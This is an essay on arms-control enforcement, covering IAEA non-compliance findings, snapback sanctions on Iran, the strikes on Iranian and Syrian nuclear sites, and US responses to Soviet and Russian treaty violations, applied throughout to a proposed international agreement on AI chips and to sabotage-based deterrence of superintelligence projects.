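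The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, and enough material for at least 30 more, according to The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal*. These figures are uncertain. In August, Trump put the number at 57, and a day later South Korea's defence minister told lawmakers it was generally believed to be between 80 and 120, according to CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). On any of these figures, three decades of findings, resolutions and sanctions have failed to restore compliance. They may have slowed the programme or discouraged other governments from copying it, but we can't tell from this record alone.

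### The governments that escaped a finding

In August 2004, while preparing a declaration under stricter new inspection rules, South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then learned of older experiments, including the separation of a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. South Korea said its scientists had done all this without the government's knowledge.

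The laser work had produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The IAEA's threshold for the amount of highly enriched uranium that might be enough for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, more than 100,000 times as much. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, called the failure to report the experiments "a matter of serious concern". The Board's chair repeated the phrase that November, but added that the quantities were not significant and that the experiments seemed to have stopped. The Board adopted no resolution and did not report South Korea to the Council.

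Egypt got similar treatment a few months later. IAEA staff had read Egyptian scientific publications and noticed nuclear work, some of it up to 40 years old, that Egypt had never declared. ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, blamed sloppiness and poor oversight and saw no sign of a weapons programme. In his February 2005 report he called the repeated failures "a matter of concern", and the Board again made no formal finding.

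Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department at the time, objected to both decisions in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He thought that South Korea had clearly been non-compliant and that political considerations had helped it escape. Findlay recounts that South Korea had refused IAEA requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003 and lobbied hard in Washington against a referral. Some American officials did not want an ally treated like Iran, but John Bolton, a senior State Department official, suggested that a report to the Council could prove South Korea had nothing to hide.

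Two other cases help to separate leniency towards friends from leniency towards small or corrected breaches.

| State and year of the Board's decision | What it had hidden | How the IAEA learned of it | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | Separation of about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | A new government reported its predecessor | Noted non-compliance and told the Council "for information purposes" |
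| Libya, 2004 | More than a decade of work on enrichment, and weapon design documents | Libya announced it after secret talks with Britain and the United States | Found non-compliance and told the Council "for information purposes" |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | Mostly from South Korea itself | No formal finding and no report |
| Egypt, 2005 | Nuclear material, facilities and experiments | Its own staff noticed scientific publications | No formal finding and no report |

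Libya had by far the most serious programme of the four and poor relations with the West, yet it escaped punishment because it handed over its equipment and opened its sites. This suggests that cooperation mattered a great deal. Romania's case is harder to reconcile with a neutral standard. Its breach was tiny and its new government had reported it at once, but the Board still recorded non-compliance and informed the Council. The Board took neither step against South Korea, which had been less open. Alliance politics may explain the difference, but so may a change in IAEA practice. From 2003 the Agency's staff no longer felt bound to use the word "non-compliance" and left that judgement to the Board.

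A chip agreement would also need to allow leniency. A company that finds 300 broken seals and reports them the same day should be treated more leniently than one that waits for inspectors to find them, or companies will have little reason to report. But the Romanian and Libyan cases show that the Board could be lenient and still record the breach. If a chip agreement's governing body forgives a friendly government without recording the breach, it will find it harder to condemn another government for the same conduct later.

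Some governments treat even the prospect of such a record as a penalty. South Korea dismissed staff and created a new oversight body, although it had not been penalized with sanctions. Egypt later sent ElBaradei a letter accusing the Agency of incompetence or ill will over another discovery, of highly enriched uranium particles. By his own account, he told the Egyptian ambassador to withdraw the letter or he would describe Egypt's failings to the Board in detail. Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days.

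## Iran, Syria, automatic sanctions and armed attack

The IAEA Board has formally found six states non-compliant: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Foreign aircraft have bombed nuclear sites in both Iran and Syria. Iran has also faced snapback, a sanctions procedure designed to get around a veto.

### Iran's first referral

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared plant at Natanz to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bombs use about 90%. IAEA inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. Britain, France and Germany negotiated a pause in enrichment, which kept the case away from the Security Council for about two years. Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005, and on 24 September the Board found it non-compliant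 by 22 votes to one. Russia and China were among the 12 members that abstained, and the Board put off reporting Iran to the Council.

On 4 February 2006 the Board voted 27 to three to send the report, this time with Russia and China in favour. Since December 2003 Iran had voluntarily given inspectors wider powers under an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA (2025), this ended in February 2006, so the inspectors lost those powers ten months before Iran suffered any sanctions.

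The Council first ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006, 15 months after the Board's finding. This was much faster than the thirteen and a half years it took to impose the first sanctions on North Korea, but in 15 months the 300 chips in the earlier example could still finish 11 banned training runs. The Council added further sanctions in March 2007, March 2008 and June 2010. Russia and China voted for every round after bargaining over the contents. The December 2006 resolution let Russia keep supplying the power reactor it was building at Bushehr.

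Iran went from a test line of 164 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000 by 2013. It reached a nuclear deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States in July 2015, after the United States and the European Union had added much heavier sanctions of their own on its oil and banks. Iran promised to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and accept closer inspection. In return, it got relief from most nuclear-related sanctions, including the UN's.

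### How snapback turns the veto round

Western governments feared that if Iran cheated after the UN sanctions had ended, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231, with which the Council endorsed the deal, solved this by changing what the Council would vote on:

1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that it believes another party is seriously failing to keep its commitments. This starts a 30-day clock.
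2. Any Council member can propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes before the 30 days run out. The resolution needs the usual nine votes and no veto.
4. If the resolution fails, the Council's six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

Any permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto sanctions, so Russia alone can block them. Under snapback, sanctions return unless the Council votes to continue relief, so the United States, Britain or France alone can bring them back by vetoing relief. Russia can't veto the return of sanctions because the Council never votes on it. The chance of a penalty then depends mainly on whether one party is willing to complain.

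The procedure was slower than it looked because the deal's own dispute process could take 35 days before a complaint reached the Council. The total of 65 days is much longer than the 39 days the 300 chips would need.

It also left room for argument about who could complain. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. In August 2020 his government tried to trigger snapback anyway. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a party, and the Council's president took no action.

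The United States had also punished Iran while Iran was complying, by leaving the deal and restoring American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, again stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60% that April.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, so ending it required no veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline also got four votes. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September.

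Russia and China refused to recognise the return of sanctions. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had skipped its dispute process. In October they joined Iran in declaring that resolution 2231 had expired. They could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could decline to enforce them at their own ports and banks. The Council's sanctions committees also work by consensus, so either country could block new targets. Snapback therefore makes a penalty more likely but does little to stop a dissenting great power from weakening it.

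Negotiators could still borrow the idea for a chip agreement. World trade rules already work in a similar way. Until the United States crippled the appeals system by blocking new judges, rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. In the draft AI agreement, either the United States or China can block a finding. If a member's access to imported chips instead lapsed after a complaint unless both countries agreed to continue it, neither could protect a friend alone, but either could cut off an innocent member by withholding its agreement. Snapback on sanctions also restores only penalties that existed before. Iran was already under sanctions when it made its deal, but most governments joining a chip agreement would not be.

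### The second finding and two wars

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant again. Nineteen governments voted in favour, 11 abstained, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), mostly concerned old activities. Iran had not explained uranium particles found at undeclared sites, and it had cleaned up some of the evidence. Inspectors linked the sites to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The Board again put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and expressed support for the talks under way between Iran and the United States.

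Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its underground plant at Fordow, DW reported. The next morning Israel began bombing Iran. During the 12-day war, American aircraft struck the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began. Under a new law, Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

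Inspections partly resumed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for inspectors to return, and by November they had visited many of the sites the attacks had missed. The Board then passed another resolution pressing Iran for access and information about its uranium. Iran cancelled the September agreement in response, according to Davenport (2025) in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

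A second war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and the attackers hit nuclear sites again. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged Council action unlikely because Russia and China had joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

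By mid-November 2026, inspectors had no access to any Iranian nuclear facility except the Bushehr power plant, which they had visited in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reported that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but doesn't know how much has survived in total.

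Inspectors also don't know the exact location or condition of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Iran says the attacks made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Unexploded bombs and collapsed tunnels may be part of the reason, but Iran also wants to trade access for a wider political agreement.

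### Syria

Syria, a member of the NPT, secretly built a reactor near Deir ez-Zor, in the east of the country. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside it and showed them to the American government in 2007. President George W. Bush proposed exposing the reactor and taking the case to the IAEA and the Security Council. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, rejected this, and on 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor.

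Syria denied that the bombed building had been a reactor, demolished what was left and put up a new building on the site. It let inspectors in once, in June 2008, and they found uranium particles that Syria couldn't convincingly explain. It refused further visits to the site. The Board found Syria non-compliant on 9 June 2011, almost four years after the bombing, by 17 votes to six with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which heard a briefing in July and took no action.

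Inspectors returned to the site only in August 2026, after rebels had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and a new government had promised to cooperate. This was their first access since 2008, according to Fayez and Dincel's *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site* (2026). ABC News reported in *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) that the IAEA could now establish that Assad's government had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel plant and a fuel store. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the reactor was nearly complete when Israel bombed it and could have produced material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

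The new government also led inspectors to an undeclared site. They found 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, 55 tonnes of it already in fuel rods, according to a Vietnamese news report, Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật*. The bombing had ended Syria's means of producing plutonium, but inspectors could not account for the fuel until almost 19 years later.

### What force achieved

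| Attack | Timing of the formal finding | Damage | Inspections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, September 2007 | Almost four years later | Destroyed a nearly complete reactor | One visit to the site in 2008, then none until 2026 |
| Iran, June 2025 | One day earlier | Destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants | None at bombed sites, some at others |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Eight months earlier, but before any referral | Hit nuclear sites again | By November, only Bushehr |

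Syria is the strongest case for using force to stop a programme. Its reactor was a single large building that it had built with North Korean help and could not easily replace, and nobody has found evidence that Assad started another. Iran had several plants, thousands of trained staff and a stock of enriched uranium that it could move. In July 2025 the US Defense Department estimated that the bombing had set Iran back by one to two years. The attackers went to war again eight months after the bombing, so they evidently did not think the problem was solved.

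Bombing may also make a government want the weapon more. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into its secret weapons programme.

Like the Syrian reactor, a data centre with 100,000 chips would take a long time to replace. It is also large, hot and hard to hide. But 300 chips would fit in a lorry and a finished model on a few drives, so, like the Iranian uranium, they could be moved before an attack. Bombing the data centre while a model is still in training could deny its owner most of what it hoped to gain from tampering, provided it had no copy elsewhere. A later attack would destroy the hardware but leave the owner with the model, and inspectors might no longer be able to monitor the surviving chips.

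None of these attacks was a penalty that followed from a formal finding. In Syria, Israel acted on intelligence it had not given to the inspectors. Israel would probably have attacked Iran in June 2025 even without the finding, although the attack came so soon afterwards that it looks like a response. Iran's envoy to the IAEA said the attack proved the "hidden agenda" of the resolution's sponsors, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*. But nobody could have planned such a campaign overnight, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and originally meant to attack in April 2025. Trump had also given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and he pointed out on 13 June that this was day 61. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public.

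The second war fits the same pattern. Mint notes that it began a day after the IAEA reported renewed activity near bombed sites. But the Board did not refer Iran to the Council for another six months.

A government considering tampering therefore faces two separate risks, an attack and a formal finding. If it has a strong enemy with good intelligence, it may be attacked before inspectors finish their work. Without such an enemy, it may never be attacked, whatever the inspectors find. This makes force a weaker penalty for breaking rules. It also gives governments a reason to distrust inspectors if they believe that inspection reports help an enemy choose targets or justify bombing.

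### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the fear of such attacks to restrain AI development, a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that each state would hold back because it knew this.

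The sabotage could escalate from spying to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it safer by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack and building data centres away from cities.

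The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Each superpower threatened to retaliate after an unmistakable event, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before its rival finishes, based on intelligence about software inside a guarded building. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives a closer precedent from the 1960s, when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

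Critics doubt that the arrangement would be stable. A LessWrong post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, where no side can do better by changing only its own strategy. A state that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage may gain by training in secret, and a rival that can't rule this out may gain by attacking early. The post warns that this uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely.

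*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as an alternative to an AI race. But if developers become good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, rivals can threaten them only with missiles, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. The security that any developer wants for protecting its models from theft would therefore also remove the milder ways to deter it.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics published in AI Frontiers, argues that the danger comes from superintelligence itself. If a state might use it to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, those rivals have a strong reason to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM. On this view, governments can only manage the danger with clear warnings or leave it unmanaged.

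This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would create the conflict, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would work as a deterrent. Iran lived under such threats for about two decades. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer program to destroy many of its centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching. American intelligence agencies still judged in early 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb. Fear of attack may have kept Iran from taking the last step to a bomb, but Iran still came close. Deterring only the last step would be poor protection with AI, because nobody knows which step that is.

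### Protective Actions in the draft agreement

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They could target a member, a state that has left the agreement or a state that never joined.

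The article also requires that force be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Economic sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. The attacker must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and must not seek territory or a change of government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. The Executive Council reviews afterwards whether the action met them.

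Scher and colleagues sensibly argue for spelling this out, since a warning deters better when its target understands it. But the safeguards against abuse are weak, because the attacker judges the evidence itself and the review comes only after the attack. The United States and China could apparently each block a ruling against themselves, as with any other finding.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer would extend it to a computer program that might become dangerous. The Charter also takes priority over other treaties, so members of an AI agreement can't give themselves a right to bomb a country that the Charter protects. When Israel destroyed Osirak, the Security Council, including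 the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

Even the duty to explain an attack could make retaliation more likely. Israel did not officially acknowledge its bombing in Syria until 2018. Its silence let Assad pretend that little had happened, which made it easier for him not to retaliate. A government that publicly announces an attack on a rival's data centre makes it harder for that rival to hold back.

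Iran's case also suggests that an attack may be hard to end. Under Article XII, an attacker must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the chips are verified as surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The first two conditions depend on inspection, which Iran refused at its bombed sites. If a country attacked under Article XII also refused inspection, the attack would have to stop only when the attacker decided that the threat was over.

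Most tampering would fall well below the threshold for using force. The banned training run in the broken-seals example is small by recent standards. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as much computing as that run to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Better algorithms will get more from the same computing, but a government would still struggle to defend bombing a country over a single run of this size.

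### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear sites, but the United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have them. An attacker has to weigh the harm it would prevent against the chance of nuclear war multiplied by the loss from such a war. Suppose it puts that chance at one in a thousand and the loss at 1,000,000 units, on a scale where an unlocked cluster of chips is worth 100. The expected loss from attacking is then 1,000 units, ten times the cluster's value. The cluster's owner can do the same calculation and will not take the threat seriously.

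An attack could still look like the safer choice if the attacker believes that its rival is close to a superintelligence that could disarm it, because it might then expect a loss as great as the loss from a nuclear war. MAIM rests partly on the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate even nuclear-armed rivals, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The threat of attack is only as credible as that belief, so a government that publicly dismisses talk of superintelligence can't convincingly threaten war to prevent it.

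Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from every attack. Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers at their bases in June 2025, and India bombed targets in Pakistan a month earlier. Neither attack led to nuclear war. But Ukraine was already fighting a Russian invasion, and India was responding to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, for which it blamed Pakistan. A government that bombed a data centre in peacetime would be starting the fight. The most likely response would be an attack on its own data centres rather than a nuclear strike. The lower risk of nuclear retaliation makes a threat to bomb somewhat more believable, but the risk to the government's own data centres makes carrying it out less attractive.

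Covert sabotage carries less risk of war than armed attack, so a nuclear-armed state has more reason to expect it. But secrecy makes it a weaker penalty. If engineers blame a ruined training run on faulty software, the project loses time, but its government doesn't learn that anyone has punished it. If the saboteur reveals itself, the government learns it was punished, but also gains a reason to retaliate and a good idea of which weaknesses to repair.

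## United States responses to Soviet and Russian treaty violations

The United States and the Soviet Union each judged the other's compliance with their nuclear treaties, without outside inspectors or an international body that could rule on a breach. A government that suspected cheating could complain privately at the Standing Consultative Commission, a committee of officials from both countries, but it decided for itself how to respond. A chip agreement between the United States and China might work similarly, so past US responses to Soviet and Russian violations are a useful guide to what a nuclear-armed country could expect if it cheated.

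### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred both superpowers from building a nationwide defence against missiles. Such a defence needs large radars that take years to build, so limits on radars would warn each side if the other began preparing a defence. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of each country's territory and face outward.

In July 1983 an American spy satellite spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Cloud and long winter nights had hidden several years of work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The nearest border was more than 465 miles away, and the radar faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, and the treaty allowed space-tracking radars anywhere.

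President Ronald Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation (Reagan Library, 1984). In 1985 he dropped the words "almost certainly". His officials could not agree on what to do next. The Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations", the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted Moscow to settle the old charges before anyone signed a new treaty, and the State Department wanted future treaties drafted more clearly. By 1988 American officials had raised the radar at eight successive meetings of the Commission.

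Some Soviet officials privately accepted that the Americans were right. Katayev (1986), an arms specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. In November 1987 six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, set out options in a memo, the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They hoped to mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its radars in Greenland and Britain, which they also considered illegal. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. That commitment would have held back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence plan.

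In July 1988 Reagan's advisers argued over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The declaration would have let the United States suspend some or all of the treaty. Reagan's national security adviser set out both sides (Powell, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). Supporters thought that if Reagan could not call this a material breach, no later president would act on a less obvious one. Opponents pointed out that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty, and feared that a declaration followed by no action would look weak. The opponents had a point, because a violator that receives no penalty after a formal finding learns that r, the chance of a penalty after detection, is low.

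Reagan chose a middle course. After a review of the treaty that August, his delegation announced in the *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988, published by the Federation of American Scientists) that the radar made new agreements on strategic or space weapons impossible. The delegation reserved the option of declaring a material breach, but Reagan left office without doing so.

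The Soviet Union halted construction that October and offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research. President George H. W. Bush, who took office in January 1989, did not accept this as enough. In September Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, promised him that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Workers began taking the radar down in May 1990, and the two countries signed START, the treaty that Reagan had withheld, in July 1991.

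### Whether American pressure brought it down

A commentary in Asia Times credits the outcome to steady American pressure. The timing gives this some support, since the Soviet Union dropped its conditions within 13 months of the United States tying the radar to START. Soviet officials had proposed mothballing the radar, trading it for the American radars, giving a ten-year guarantee and converting it into a research centre, and American officials rejected each proposal. The American demands were also specific. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, by Nitze and Timbie, listed both antennas and the buildings that held them for destruction, but said the power supply could perhaps stay.

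But the Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had rejected the same complaint. Gorbachev also withdrew the army from Afghanistan and, in December 1988, announced a cut of half a million troops, and a dispute over a radar cannot explain either decision. Withholding START hurt him because he wanted the treaty. Moscow therefore gave way because he had changed Soviet policy, though American persistence explains why it demolished the radar instead of finding it a new use.

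The radar was also easy to give up. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), arms control analyst Michael Krepon cites two former Soviet experts to argue that the military built it inland mainly because a legal site in the far north would have been much harder and more expensive. The radar never went into operation, whereas a government that had trained a powerful AI model on unlocked chips would be giving up a finished asset.

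### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Emigrants brought reports of an accident at a military laboratory.

By March 1980 most American intelligence agencies thought it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved biological weapons but found too little evidence of current production, according to its *Intelligence Assessment*. A spokesman then publicly cited "disturbing indications" of a violation. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and TIME's *Infected meat or a weapon?* presented the affair as an overreaction by the Carter administration.

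Reagan's report of January 1984 declared a Soviet violation outright. But it also included unconvincing claims about toxin attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, which made the charge about the weapons programme easier to dismiss. In February 1987 Reagan kept the old finding even though a secret review he signed, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, conceded that a year of work on new reports of toxin attacks had produced "no positive results".

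The same directive set out the general American response to Soviet violations: reports to Congress, diplomatic protests, briefings for allies, and a promise to take the violations into account when planning American forces. For biological weapons this amounted to no penalty, because the United States had given up its own in 1969 and did not want them back, so it could not respond in kind. Under an agreement on AI chips, the injured party would also be unable to respond in kind if it had no use for what the violator was doing.

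American and British officials learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected in October 1989. He had run one of the four main institutes of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid much of the work, according to slides by CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The two governments then pressed Gorbachev privately and did not publicise the discovery, because they needed his help to end the Cold War and did not want to weaken him at home.

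After the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme to Bush in early 1992. He banned further offensive work on 11 April and soon afterwards publicly blamed the military for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September, a Russian deputy foreign minister said the work had run from 1946 until March 1992, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The Soviet Union had therefore been violating the convention since it took effect.

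Even then, Russia did not fully correct the violation. It told the United States and Britain that it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research budget by 30%, and the three governments agreed to visit each other's sites. But American officials suspected in 1992 that Russian officers were hiding parts of the programme from Yeltsin (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow*). The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, before foreigners had seen the main military laboratories. Since 2021 the US State Department has again reported that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

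### SALT II and the 131st bomber

The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited long-range nuclear weapons and let each side develop one new type of intercontinental missile. The US Senate never approved it, but in 1982 Reagan promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its new missile, and in February 1983 it also began testing the SS-25, which it described as an improved version of an old one.

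A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the load it could carry). American analysts had to measure these from a distance, and the Soviet Union encrypted nearly all the radio signals from its tests. In January 1984 Reagan called the SS-25 a "probable violation" and the encryption a definite violation.

Reagan still kept to the SALT II limits for almost three years. A presidential advisory committee had written a harsher report, which he held back for ten months until October 1984, near the end of his re-election campaign (TIME's *A report on arms infractions*). In June 1985 he decided to dismantle a missile submarine to stay within the agreement. That December his spokesman confirmed that the United States would keep honouring SALT II after it expired, on the same day Reagan sent Congress a report with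 nine charges of Soviet violations.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that SALT limits would no longer govern American forces. The Soviet Union still had several months to change course, because the United States would stay under the limits until it equipped its 131st bomber with cruise missiles (Reagan Library 1986), which it did on 28 November. The Soviet government denounced the decision and continued deploying the SS-25, but said it would keep to the SALT II totals for the time being.

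This was a mild penalty even on paper. The United States added some cruise missiles but pledged to deploy no more launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union. The grace period arose largely because Reagan had decided, for budget reasons, to retire two old submarines that were not worth refuelling. He called his existing programmes for new missiles and missile defence the most important response to Soviet cheating, although he had wanted both for other reasons. In the formula for deterrence, L includes only the losses that a violator could have avoided by complying, so it excludes weapons that the other side would have built anyway.

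### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, around 2008. By the end of 2011 American officials had concluded that it posed a problem under the treaty. They raised the problem with Russia in 2013, and in July 2014 the United States publicly found Russia in violation.

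The evidence was harder to show than a radar. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed test launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a lorry. Each test could look lawful on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A chip owner could try something similar by splitting a banned training run into jobs that each stay under the limit.

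President Barack Obama's government protested, looked for a settlement and studied military options. Russia denied the violation and by early 2017 had begun to deploy the missile. In December 2017 President Donald Trump's government barred two Russian firms, Novator and Titan-Barrikady, from receiving goods subject to US export rules and began research on an American missile of the banned type. The export ban cannot have hurt much, because Novator's parent company had been under American sanctions over Ukraine since 2014.

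Trump said in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty. In December his secretary of state declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply, this time with the support of all the NATO allies. Russia displayed a missile container to journalists and claimed that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, left on 2 August, and tested a land-based cruise missile 16 days later.

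Russia gained from the treaty's end. It kept a missile it had already built, could deploy it without breaking a treaty, and could tell Europeans that Washington had walked out. The United States gained too, because it could now deploy such missiles to counter China, which had never joined the treaty and had built up a large force of them. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher of the formerly banned type to the Philippines. Krepon suspects that the Russian General Staff and the Pentagon both recovered weapons that Gorbachev and Reagan had taken from them, though he calls this speculative.

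European governments fared worst, because they lost a treaty that had removed a whole class of missiles aimed at them. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped its declared moratorium on deploying such weapons. Russia's main penalty for cheating was the risk that the United States might do the same. Its military planners had years to weigh that risk, during which Russia had the banned missile and the United States did not.

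### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had much better verification than SALT II. The two countries carried out 328 inspections of each other's bases, exchanged data twice a year, and notified each other when missiles and bombers moved.

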